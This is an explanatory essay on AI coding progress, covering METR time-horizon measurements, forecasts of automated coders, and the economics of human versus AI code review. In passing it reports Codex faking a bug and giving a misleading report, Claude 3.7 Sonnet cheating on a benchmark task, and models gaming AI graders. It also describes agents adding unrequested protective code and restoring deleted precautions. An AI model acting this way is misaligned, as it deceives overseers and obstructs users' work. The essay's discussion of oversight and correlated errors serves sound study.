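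METR measured the two models on different suites of tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the newer suite has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take a person eight hours or longer, up from 14. Opus 4.5 also has results on the newer suite, which allow a fairer comparison.

| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | older | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
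| Claude Opus 4.5 | newer | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 7.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | newer | 16 h or more | 3 h 06 min | about 5 or more |

The change of suite accounts for a good part of the fall from 10.7 to about 5, and the rest may not reflect a real gain in consistency. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the 50% horizon given for Mythos Preview is a minimum. If the true figure was about 24 hours, its ratio would be the same as Opus 4.5's. But the 80% horizon grew by a factor of 4.4 on the newer suite, so models can now complete much longer tasks fairly reliably.

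METR gets these horizons by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. On that curve, the odds of success fall by the same proportion each time the task doubles in length. For Opus 4.5 on the older suite, the odds are 4 to 1 at 27 minutes and 1 to 1 at 4 hours 49 minutes. That is about 3.4 doublings, so the odds fall by a third with each one. If the curve also held for very short tasks, Opus 4.5 would be 95% reliable only on tasks under two minutes.

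That last figure is hard to reconcile with people's experience of the model, and there are reasons to think the curve is too flat. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* noted that the model solved about a quarter of the tasks between two and four hours long but about half of those between four and sixteen. A curve in which success only falls as tasks get longer can't fit this pattern. He suggested that a few odd failures on tasks of under a minute might have pulled down the 80% horizon.

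METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that errors in estimated task lengths tend to make the 80% horizon too short and, for the strongest models, the 50% horizon too long. As rough corrections, METR adds 20% to the 80% horizon and subtracts 30% from those models' 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 on the older suite, this would reduce the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon from 10.7 to about 6, which is still a considerable gap. METR stresses that both corrections are very uncertain.

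### Weaknesses that disappeared

Lists of what models can't do go out of date quickly. According to Goedecke, people were still better than models at making working changes to large codebases at the start of 2026, but no longer were when he wrote later that year. He therefore advises engineers against retreating into a difficult speciality. If models can make progress on problems connected with the Riemann hypothesis, he expects them to write good graphics code and hardware drivers soon too.

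Willison claimed in a talk on 25 September that only people could make a game fun. On 20 October he published a counterexample, the game that Claude Opus 5.5 had improved. Anthropic had released that model three days before the talk, so the claim may already have been wrong when he made it. Willison has since had good results on several other small games. He also says that Fable 5.2's taste matches his own almost exactly, and he credits the model with many fixes and features in his projects over three weeks.

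Code quality improved as well, although tests don't measure it directly. In METR's 2026 study, the main difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 was that many changes that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the progress was mostly in quality. Willison predicted in January 2026 that it would become undeniable that models write good code, and in September he thought this had happened. He and the maintainers in METR's study may both be right, since he used newer models and could ask for corrections.

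### How a gap stops mattering

A company can train a weakness out of a model if it has a way to recognise better work. Luu heard from people in the field that models become good at tasks for which somebody has built a suitable training environment, and he thinks the lack of one may explain why models write such poor tests. FrontierCode checks an agent's new tests automatically by running them on the original program, before the bug fix. If the tests pass there, they can't detect the bug. A developer could use the same check as a reward in training.

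A second model can judge qualities such as readability. METR thinks the gap between tests and human review is less likely to be fundamental if such judges give useful rewards at scale. Astra's reception shows how this could go wrong. A model that learns to get high scores from an AI grader may drift from what the user asked for, and those scores won't reveal it.

Repeated attempts and tests can compensate for a model's weakness without removing it. If an agent succeeds half the time, its attempts are independent and a perfect test identifies the successes, three attempts raise its success rate to 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. Real attempts are less independent. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed tasks half the time, its overall success rate would be 50%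 with one attempt and 62.5% with three. More attempts could raise the rate to at most about 67%, because it would still fail on the third of tasks it never solves.

Luu gets good results from independent checks. Before he trusts a bug report, he has several agents try to confirm it and tells some of them to take a contrary view. This substantially reduces false alarms. He also relies on fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see what breaks. Agents can set this up in minutes and often find serious bugs, but they miss basic cases unless a person tells them what to vary in the inputs. As of June 2026, Luu had not managed to build a system that kept improving software without outside feedback, such as human advice or users' complaints.

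Goedecke is much more pessimistic about agents that review each other. He argues that even different models share the tendencies to ignorance and paranoia, and that reviewers trained to find fault will keep asking for more protective code. His view is compatible with Luu's results. Running the program can usually show whether a bug exists, but whether the shop needs protection against data that is ten milliseconds old depends on the shop, and three agents that don't know what the shop needs can't judge this any better than one.

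A person can also work around the weakness. An engineer can tell the agent which module handles dates, or delete a fallback that the program doesn't need. Goedecke says this takes confidence, because agents produce persuasive arguments for their precautions and sometimes put deleted ones back. Some Astra users give it only narrow problems. One has another AI manage Astra to keep it on task, so the workaround does not always need a person at every step.

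### Lasting learning as a structural gap

Some weaknesses may persist despite more training of the usual kind. The most likely one is that models don't retain what they learn from experience. Using a model doesn't change its internal numbers, so each session begins with the same model plus whatever text the harness supplies. An engineer who breaks the invoices in March will probably remember it in June, while an agent will repeat the mistake unless someone has written it down where the agent will look.

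Goedecke thinks models will keep making errors of ignorance and paranoia until somebody solves continuous learning or lets models take in vastly more text at once. Caution is sensible for a newcomer, but after two years with a system, an engineer can say that a certain value never changes and leave out the code that guards against it changing.

METR's time horizons barely measure this kind of knowledge. Its tasks are self-contained, and a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours, not someone familiar with the project. The time horizon could therefore grow without any progress on this gap.

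Yang describes three ways to give an agent the context it lacks. Users can write the context down, but they have to do it again for every project. They can teach the agent to collect context itself, though it would have to talk to people to get what exists only in their heads. Or researchers could solve continual learning, so that the agent could join a team and gain experience on the job as a person does. Even then it would learn some things slowly, because it couldn't learn from releasing a feature until the feature was out and it had seen what happened.

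The best argument against a structural barrier is that models learned to make working changes in large codebases without any such breakthrough. Much of what looks like experience is in the code, documentation and change history, where an agent can search for it, so better search and longer inputs may provide most of the benefit of experience. METR also raises the possibility that some human standards for documentation and code quality will matter less if agents do the maintenance. It thinks this is somewhat unlikely, because large projects benefit from those standards whoever does the work.

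Fable 5.2 matched Willison's taste without years of working with him, which seems to support the optimistic side. But his main projects are open source and he has written about them in public for years, so much of the relevant context was available in writing. A model would have a harder time at a company where the reasons for the design exist only in two engineers' memories.

The other weaknesses seem to depend less on how the models are designed. Lasting memory would not have stopped Codex from faking a bug or Opus 4.8 from splitting a warning between two outputs. Better rewards in training might prevent both, if developers can build checks that models don't learn to game. Unclear writing also seems to depend on what companies choose to train models to do.

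Yang expected METR's trend to break once agents needed more context than a harness could provide on the spot. METR's tasks can't show whether he was right because they are self-contained. A better test would be to give an agent and a newly hired engineer the same private codebase, let both keep notes, and compare their changes in the first week with those after six months. If the engineer pulled ahead over that time, it would show that the agent had learned less from working in the codebase, and forecasts of when AI could replace a company's programmers would have to account for that.

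## Forecasts of AI that could replace a company's programmers

Forecasting when AI could replace programmers requires estimating how benchmark performance translates into ability to do the job. Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods in the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. The first extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the length of task that the job seems to require. The second predicts when AI will match the best people on a benchmark of research engineering, then adds time for each way in which the job is harder than the benchmark. Both predict when the superhuman coder will arrive, assuming that no war, pandemic or deliberate slowdown delays progress.

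### Extending the time horizon

The time-horizon method uses a starting length, a required length and a doubling time. A convenient starting length is the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR put at 16 hours or more in spring 2026. If the required length is a work-month of 167 hours, the horizon has to double about 3.4 times from 16 hours. The doubling time was about seven months in METR's data for 2019 to 2025, but more recent estimates are close to four months.

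| Start | Target | Doublings | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% success) | work-month, 167 hours | 3.4 | 13.5 months | 24 months |
| 16 hours (50% success) | work-year, 2,000 hours | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| 3.1 hours (80% success) | work-month, 167 hours | 5.8 | 23 months | 40 months |
| 3.1 hours (80% success) | work-year, 2,000 hours | 9.3 | 37 months | 65 months |

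Models would complete month-long tasks with 50% success between mid-2027 and spring 2028, and year-long tasks between summer 2028 and spring 2030. Mythos Preview's time horizon is shorter at 80% success, so reaching the same task lengths at that rate would take another 2.4 doublings, or about 9 to 17 months longer. Anthropic extrapolates more loosely and says that tasks of several weeks could come within reach in 2027.

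METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from 16 hours to 40 takes 1.3 doublings, or about five months at that rate, so the result is roughly what the trend predicted for the autumn. The comparison is loose because METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks. If the 40 hours are a 50% horizon, models would reach a work-month in about seven months and a work-year in about 20 months, both counted from this measurement.

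The required length is much harder to settle. Lifland estimated ten years of work on METR's tasks and Jurkovic estimated a month and a half, both at an 80% success rate. Lifland's own 80% confidence interval ran from one month to 1,200 years, a factor of 14,400, or 13.8 doublings. At the 4.5 months per doubling that the forecast assumed, his uncertainty about the required length alone spreads the forecast date over more than five years.

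### When real work is harder than the benchmark

Suppose a model's time horizon on real work at a company is *k* times shorter than on METR's benchmark, so that a 16-hour benchmark horizon becomes 16/*k* hours. Reaching a real horizon of *T* hours then requires a benchmark horizon of *kT* hours, which is log2(*kT*/16) = log2(*T*/16) + log2(*k*) doublings away. The gap therefore adds log2(*k*) doublings, whatever the starting point and target. A constant tenfold gap adds 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one. Even a hundredfold gap adds only 27 months at the faster rate.

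Lifland's ten-year figure already includes a gap of this kind. He thought six months would be enough if the tasks were real and the times came from the best engineers working with strong incentives. Ten years is twenty times as long, which adds 4.3 doublings.

A growing gap delays the forecast date much more than a constant one. If the gap is tenfold now, the real horizon is 1.6 hours. If that horizon doubles every four months, as the benchmark horizon does, it will reach a work-month in 27 months. If it doubles every eight months, it will take 54 months, and the gap will also double every eight months.

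The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this is happening. From figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work, he calculates gaps of 33-fold and 41-fold at 80% success, and he finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. Constant gaps of this size would add only 20 or 21 months to a forecast, so his case depends on the gap growing, and five months is a short period for establishing that. His benchmark figures are also estimates, derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index. A specialist may be up to ten times faster than the people METR times, so part of the gap comes from whose speed is used to measure task length, but that part should stay about the same from month to month. If the gap kept widening through 2027, it would be strong evidence against using the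 benchmark to forecast when AI could do the job.

The gap also varies with the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an essay from an AI safety group, predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of hours or days. Such an AI would already have a 50% horizon longer than a work-year on part of the job, but it still couldn't replace a programmer whose work is hard to check. A single horizon for all software tasks wouldn't show this difference.

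### The accelerating curve

In early 2025, the best 80% horizon was 15 minutes. Reaching ten work-years from there would take 16.3 doublings, or 73 months at 4.5 months per doubling, which gives a date of spring 2031. Yet the median from Lifland's first simulation was August 2027. Most of the difference comes from assuming that AI speeds up AI research and that the horizon may grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. Lifland put the probability of this faster growth at 45%, and Jurkovic put it at 40%.

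On that curve, *n* doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months. 16.3 doublings take 37 months, about half as long as at a steady rate. As *n* grows without limit, the total approaches 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028.

This makes the forecast depend surprisingly little on how good current models are. If the best horizon in early 2025 had been one second instead of 15 minutes, it would have needed almost ten more doublings to reach ten years, but would have got there only five months later. The forecast depends far more on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If each took only 5% less, the horizon would become infinite in late 2032 instead.

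An infinite horizon is conceivable, because a two-month project may need few skills that a one-month project doesn't, and an AI that plans and corrects its mistakes as well as people do might handle projects of any length. Lifland and Jurkovic also pointed out that the horizon had doubled every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every seven months over the whole period. But they had few data points, which would also fit a one-time switch to a faster steady rate. Neither argument is a reason to choose 10%.

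Lifland revised the simulation in May 2025. He made the rate of acceleration uncertain and made acceleration more likely at longer horizons, which together moved the median about six months later. A better treatment of diminishing returns in research moved it another 13 months later. With some smaller changes, the new median was February 2029. He said he relied much more on the second method because it accounts for the gaps one by one instead of including them in a required horizon.

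### A benchmark and a list of gaps

The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks such as making low-level code run faster or training a small language model to answer questions. A program scores the results. The median person scores 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best.

Lifland and Jurkovic considered the benchmark saturated at a score of 1.5, which they thought was about what the best person would average in eight hours. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores, and it reached 1.5 in 2026. They left out two of the benchmark's seven tasks, one because a model could do well on it by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

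An agent at that level would still need a lot of supervision on a real eight-hour task, so the forecasters listed the other abilities a superhuman coder needs. They estimated how long each step would take, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Each step includes the ones above it. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that co-wrote the forecast, made its own estimates.

| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
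|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long tasks with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Large changes to projects of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | The same from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Work on several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | The exact projects of leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
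| Cost and speed | 30 agents per engineer, each 30 times faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Difficulties that nobody has listed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are only a guide. Medians of lopsided estimates do not add up exactly, and the simulated total is shorter because better AI speeds up research along the way.

Most of the estimates are educated guesses. For engineering complexity, Lifland treated twice as many changed lines in files 25 times as long as a fourfold increase in size. That is two doublings, or six months at three months each. He then halved this to three months because nothing else about the tasks becomes harder at this step.

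Jurkovic had some data on the feedback gap. METR had rated its tasks for messiness, which partly reflects how little feedback a task gives. On messy tasks of more than an hour, the best model did only as well as models had done on tidier tasks seven months earlier. On shorter tasks, the lag was 15 months. This suggests that poor feedback delays AI by months rather than decades, at least on tasks that METR could still score.

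The method allows for weaknesses that persist after models beat the benchmark, but it assumes that models will overcome most of them soon afterward and all of them within a few years of progress. A gap that stayed open while the earlier ones closed would be evidence against this assumption. Suppose models could handle month-long tasks in huge codebases when somebody supplied the tests, but still couldn't work from a vague description after two more years of progress at the 2024 pace. That would be outside Jurkovic's 80% interval for the feedback gap, which ends at 18 months, but not outside Lifland's, which extends to 45 months.

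### Why FutureSearch expected a longer wait

FutureSearch's estimate for the time-horizon gap was shorter than Lifland's or Jurkovic's, but FutureSearch forecast a later date because of the parts of the job that the time horizon leaves out. Schwarz, who worked on FutureSearch's forecast, explains the main differences by comparing its estimates with the average of the other two.

Feedback was the largest, at 18.3 months against 4.5. Schwarz argues that if a project takes people six months, producing training examples or checking an AI's attempts may take about as long. RE-Bench made feedback unusually easy to get. Agents ran its scoring program 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts ran it 3.4 times.

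Lifland and Jurkovic replied that a long project already contains long stretches without useful feedback, so an AI that can finish one must have learned to work without it. Lifland also expected skills from checkable tasks to carry over to vaguer ones. But he admitted that progress on easily graded benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him, while its effect on real work had been smaller than he expected. FutureSearch took this admission as support for its own view.

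FutureSearch allowed 11 months for engineering complexity, compared with 3. It thought that a 20,000-line change to a 500,000-line project was a different kind of task from a small change, and that models might need new training methods and artificial examples to learn it. Goedecke's judgement that models caught up with people during 2026 at making working changes to large codebases is evidence against this, though changes that work can still be of poor quality.

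FutureSearch's estimate for cost was 13.5 months, against 6.5 in the other forecast, because it expected the price of a given amount of model output to fall about tenfold a year rather than fiftyfold. It allowed 14.7 months for unlisted difficulties, against 4.3. Schwarz's main candidate for such a difficulty was communication between agents. Even when people have chosen the goal, a team of agents must decide which approach to try first, who does which part and how to combine the results.

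FutureSearch's median forecast was November 2033 after allowing for politics and trouble at the companies, compared with 2028 for Jurkovic and 2030 for Lifland. FutureSearch (2025) later described the difference as a wait about three times as long.

Some evidence suggests that forecasters need to allow for problems nobody has thought of, though such an allowance is hard to argue about. In April 2025, Lifland's model gave a date of December 2028, but he moved his own median to 2030 because of unknown factors. In August 2026, he wrote that 2030 now looked more accurate.

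### From time horizons to uplift

The AI Futures Project then switched to forecasting an easier milestone, the automated coder, so its later dates are not directly comparable with those from 2025. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, its director, had moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. Lifland's median had moved by a similar amount.

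*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave the next forecasts, in August. The table shows when each forecaster thought the probability of an automated coder would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

| Forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

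These dates assume that companies develop AI as fast as technically feasible, so a delay in reaching the milestone because of a pause or new regulation would not show that the forecast was wrong.

By then, the three forecasters thought the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". They didn't know which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they assumed uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

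Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This simple calculation gives May 2028. Observers can test the method sooner, because uplift should reach 3 in January 2027 and 5 in June 2027. A stall at 3 would be evidence against the method.

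The current uplift is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated it at about 4, which may be too high. With everything else unchanged, the forecast is September 2027 if the current uplift is 4 and spring 2030 if it is 1.04.

Uplift has an advantage over the time horizon because it automatically reflects gaps in what the AI can do. If people must still do a tenth of the original work at their old speed, they can never become more than ten times faster, even if the AI does everything else instantly. For a twentyfold speedup, the human share must fall to 5% or less. A persistent capability gap would therefore make measured uplift level off.

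The full model, however, rules out a permanent gap. It represents the automated share of coding tasks as an S-shaped curve with an upper limit above 100%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that with a limit of exactly 100%, people would always be better at some important coding tasks, which the forecasters consider unrealistic. They may be right, but because they built this assumption into the model, its results aren't evidence for it.

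They also tried a method based on revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so they extrapolated that trend to the revenue they would expect a company with an automated coder to have. This assumes that customers pay more as gaps close. But revenue can also rise because a company devotes more of its computing power to customers, and it could stay high if customers bought agents for checkable work and kept their engineers for the rest.

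With Kokotajlo's inputs, the three methods gave similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be, because he chose the inputs for all three. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, although they had tried not to look at the results first. Lifland did look at some results before choosing his uplift figures.

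In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, and they later raised this to about 75%. But the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift was at only 17% of the predicted level by the forecasters' own estimate, and that the higher overall figure came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. A reply on the same site noted that revenue had since overtaken the scenario. The forecasters attributed the low uplift figure to having lowered their estimate of uplift at the scenario's starting point. Even so, uplift, the measure closest to automated coding, was the furthest behind.

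### The November 2026 update

Less than three months after the August update, the group moved its forecast dates much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) was a response to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The group calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

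All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's median for that milestone had been around 2030, according to thezvi. The milestone includes automated coding, so the 2027 forecast implies an automated coder by then or earlier.

The new dates come from several extrapolations. Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of uplift gives mid-2028. The group also reran its existing model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. The median date in those futures was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May made the forecast later.

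The futures left after this filtering were very unlikely under the model, so they combine unusual assumptions, and their median is not very informative if the model is faulty. Lifland and colleagues tried to find out why the model had been so far off but reached no firm conclusion. They also published quickly and warned of possible errors.

Outsiders can't easily check METR's measurement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because it considered the data proprietary. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, argues that more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. If so, progress would depend partly on how fast companies can keep buying chips. Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance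 of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He agrees that people should have moved their forecasts earlier, but thinks those who needed METR's report to do so had ignored months of evidence.

The November dates depend more on research taste than on coding, and the evidence about models' research taste conflicts. Halstead had already mentioned preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research questions with checkable answers. In METR's newest tests, models had to design evaluations that METR's staff would find useful, but the staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

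## The argument that people add value by steering models

METR's staff saw that the models' evaluations were useless when the models did not, and many engineers expect to stay valuable because of this kind of judgement. They argue that models will keep doing some parts of the work badly, and that people who know which parts can get better software out of a model than it would produce alone.

*The role of developer skills in agentic coding*, a memo on Martin Fowler's website, is an early statement of the argument. Its author was impressed by agents that ran tests and fixed their own errors, but "intervened, corrected and steered all the time", even in successful sessions, and often discarded the result. Goedecke has since put the argument most clearly by asking what an engineer adds that a model would not.

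### Value over replacement

In *Value over replacement in software engineering*, Goedecke separates what an engineer's work is worth from what the company would have lost by giving the job to someone else. Suppose an engineer builds a sign-up page that brings in $5 million a year. If any colleague would have built much the same page, the company would have earned the money anyway, and the engineer's value over replacement is close to zero. Goedecke defines the replacement as the median engineer the company could hire at the same level.

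Goedecke (2026) instead compares the engineer with a model. He puts the price of writing code at about a hundred dollars a month. He then asks what an engineer does that GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 wouldn't do in the same job, and why that is worth a hundred or a thousand times as much. He recommends that engineers know their codebase deeply and write clearly about technical matters, which he considers the two main things models still do badly.

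He also warns engineers against becoming "meat proxies", people who copy requests into an agent and submit the output as their own work. They add nothing to the model. Goedecke thinks not using AI at all would be better, since an engineer who writes code by hand will probably do at least a few things better than the model. Even a clever arrangement of several agents protects an engineer only temporarily, because he expects AI companies to build the same features into their products.

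But a company that uses agents rarely has to choose between an engineer and a model that nobody directs. Somebody has to give the model its requests, so the realistic replacement for the engineer is the model with the cheapest person who can do that. Suppose a model earns the company $10,000 a month when a beginner directs it and $18,000 when an experienced engineer does. The engineer's value over replacement is $8,000 a month. It would fall to zero if beginners learned to get the same result, even if the model were useless without a person. So a weakness in the model makes an engineer valuable only if few people can make up for it.

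### Five premises

The argument for steering depends on five premises:

1. Models keep some capability gaps.
2. People can recognise the mistakes that result.
3. Correcting a mistake costs less than leaving it in place.
4. Another model can't do the correcting as well.
5. The gaps last long enough to be worth learning about.

The obvious objection to the claim that gaps will last is that models have repeatedly learned to do things soon after somebody said they couldn't. Goedecke agrees that staying ahead of them is "a moving target", but says engineers should look for tasks at which models have not improved, such as those that need long familiarity with a system. The premise could also hold if every gap closed, as long as new ones kept appearing, but people would have little time to learn how to deal with each one.

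Recognising mistakes gets harder as models improve, because the remaining mistakes are subtler and the models write code faster. Luu points out that one person can now generate more code than ten people can review. Experts are also less consistent than the premise suggests. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human changes their projects had already accepted.

One reply is that people don't have to read all the code. In *What Remains of Software Engineering*, Paxton (2026) says that having a person look over every line is increasingly a waste of time. Paxton recommends having agents review the code and a person read their report, to check that the change was worth making and goes in the right direction. This works for mistakes that a short description reveals. An engineer who knows that a setting never changes can reject three thousand lines of protective code after reading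 one sentence about them. But the method would not have caught the bug that Codex faked for Luu, because the misleading part was Codex's report.

### When a review pays for itself

A simple model shows when human correction is worth its cost. An agent succeeds with probability *p*. A reviewer catches a failure with probability *d* and wrongly sends back good work with probability *f*. Each review costs *r*, each round of rework costs *c*, and a failure that nobody catches costs *L*. The average net value of a review is then

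(1 − *p*)*d*(*L* − *c*) − *pfc* − *r*.

The first term is what the company saves by catching failures and paying for rework instead of suffering the loss. The second is the cost of redoing work that was fine. The third is the cost of the review, which the company pays every time.

Suppose the reviewer catches 70% of failures and sends back 5% of good changes. A review costs $60, rework costs $200, and an uncaught failure costs $1,000. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, a review is worth $112 − $8 − $60 = $44. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time, the same review is worth $28 − $9.50 − $60 = −$41.50. The reviewer is equally accurate, but finds too few failures to cover the cost of the review. A review breaks even when the agent succeeds about 88% of the time.

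If a failure costs $10,000, review is worthwhile again. At a 95% success rate, the value of review is $343 − $9.50 − $60 = $273.50. The table shows how much a failure must cost for review to be worthwhile, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Agent's success rate | Smallest loss that justifies a review |
|---|---|
| 80% | about $690 |
| 95% | about $2,190 |
| 99% | about $10,190 |
| 99.9% | about $100,190 |

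As agents get better, people therefore review fewer changes and focus on those whose failure would do serious damage. The online shop would first stop checking changes to the look of its export button, then most changes to the export itself. It would keep checking changes to payments and to anything that deletes customers' records.

The result depends heavily on the reviewer's skill. If the reviewer catches only 35% of failures, review loses $12 even when the agent succeeds 80% of the time. If the reviewer sends back 32% of good changes, the METR maintainers' rejection rate, the value of review at an 80% success rate falls from $44 to less than $1. The 32% is a pessimistic estimate of false alarms, because some of the maintainers' rejections may have been right.

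The model also treats the reviewer's skill as fixed. According to Goedecke, people catch an agent's mistakes because they know the system, which they learn by working on it. Engineers who stop reading routine changes may therefore get worse at judging the expensive ones. A company might then have reason to pay for some reviews that lose money by this formula.

### Whether another model can do the correcting

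Goedecke supports the fourth premise with his view that AI reviewers share the blind spots of the agents they check, especially when both are the same model.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of models on 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. One model wrote a program, and a second, which could read the program but not run it, submitted either the original or a corrected version.

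| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Failures fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6%) |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 of 33 (64%) | 6 of 83 (7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 106 (3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12%) |

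GPT-5.5 fixed almost two thirds of its own failures, so a second copy doesn't always repeat the first one's mistakes. But when it reviewed Opus 4.7, the stronger writer, it broke more than four times as many programs as it fixed. Review raises the number of correct programs only if *p* is less than *d*/(*d* + *f*), where *p* is the share of programs that were already correct, *d* is the share of incorrect programs the reviewer fixes, and *f* is the share of correct programs it breaks. For GPT-5.5 reviewing Opus 4.7, that limit is about 71%, and 91% of Opus 4.7's programs were already correct. Opus 4.7 was also more useful as a writer than as a reviewer. Working alone, it solved 106 problems at 23 cents each, while GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.7 as its reviewer solved 104 at 44 cents each.

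Cost is a serious problem for the premise. Opus 4.7's reviews added about 25 cents per problem, compared with the $60 assumed above for a person. An AI reviewer can displace a human one without being as good, provided it raises the success rate enough that a further human review is no longer worth its cost. Opus 4.7 raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 72% to 90%, just past the break-even point in the example. However, contest problems state exactly what the program must do, so the experiment couldn't test for errors that come from not knowing the project.

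Most of the evidence on shared blind spots supports Goedecke. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models and models from the same developer are especially likely to make the same errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

More recent models show this effect strongly. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers to the same question. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, independently, the second is wrong in 8% of the cases that the first gets wrong. With a correlation of 0.56, it is wrong in about 60% of them. The three models together provide as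 much evidence as 1.4 independent judges, by the formula *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation.

Shared errors may not always come from the models themselves. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a cheaper kind of automatic judge made mistakes in the same places. Possible causes include similar training, unstated grading conventions, and disagreement among the people whose grades were treated as correct. Software also has many unstated conventions, and a new human reviewer wouldn't know them either.

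Mixing models looks more useful in an experiment closer to ordinary code review. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), apparently all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by new sessions of the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by another company's model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from that model's skill rather than from its being different. The same-model results are also less reliable, because Song has no raw outputs for them and excluded one run of doubtful origin.

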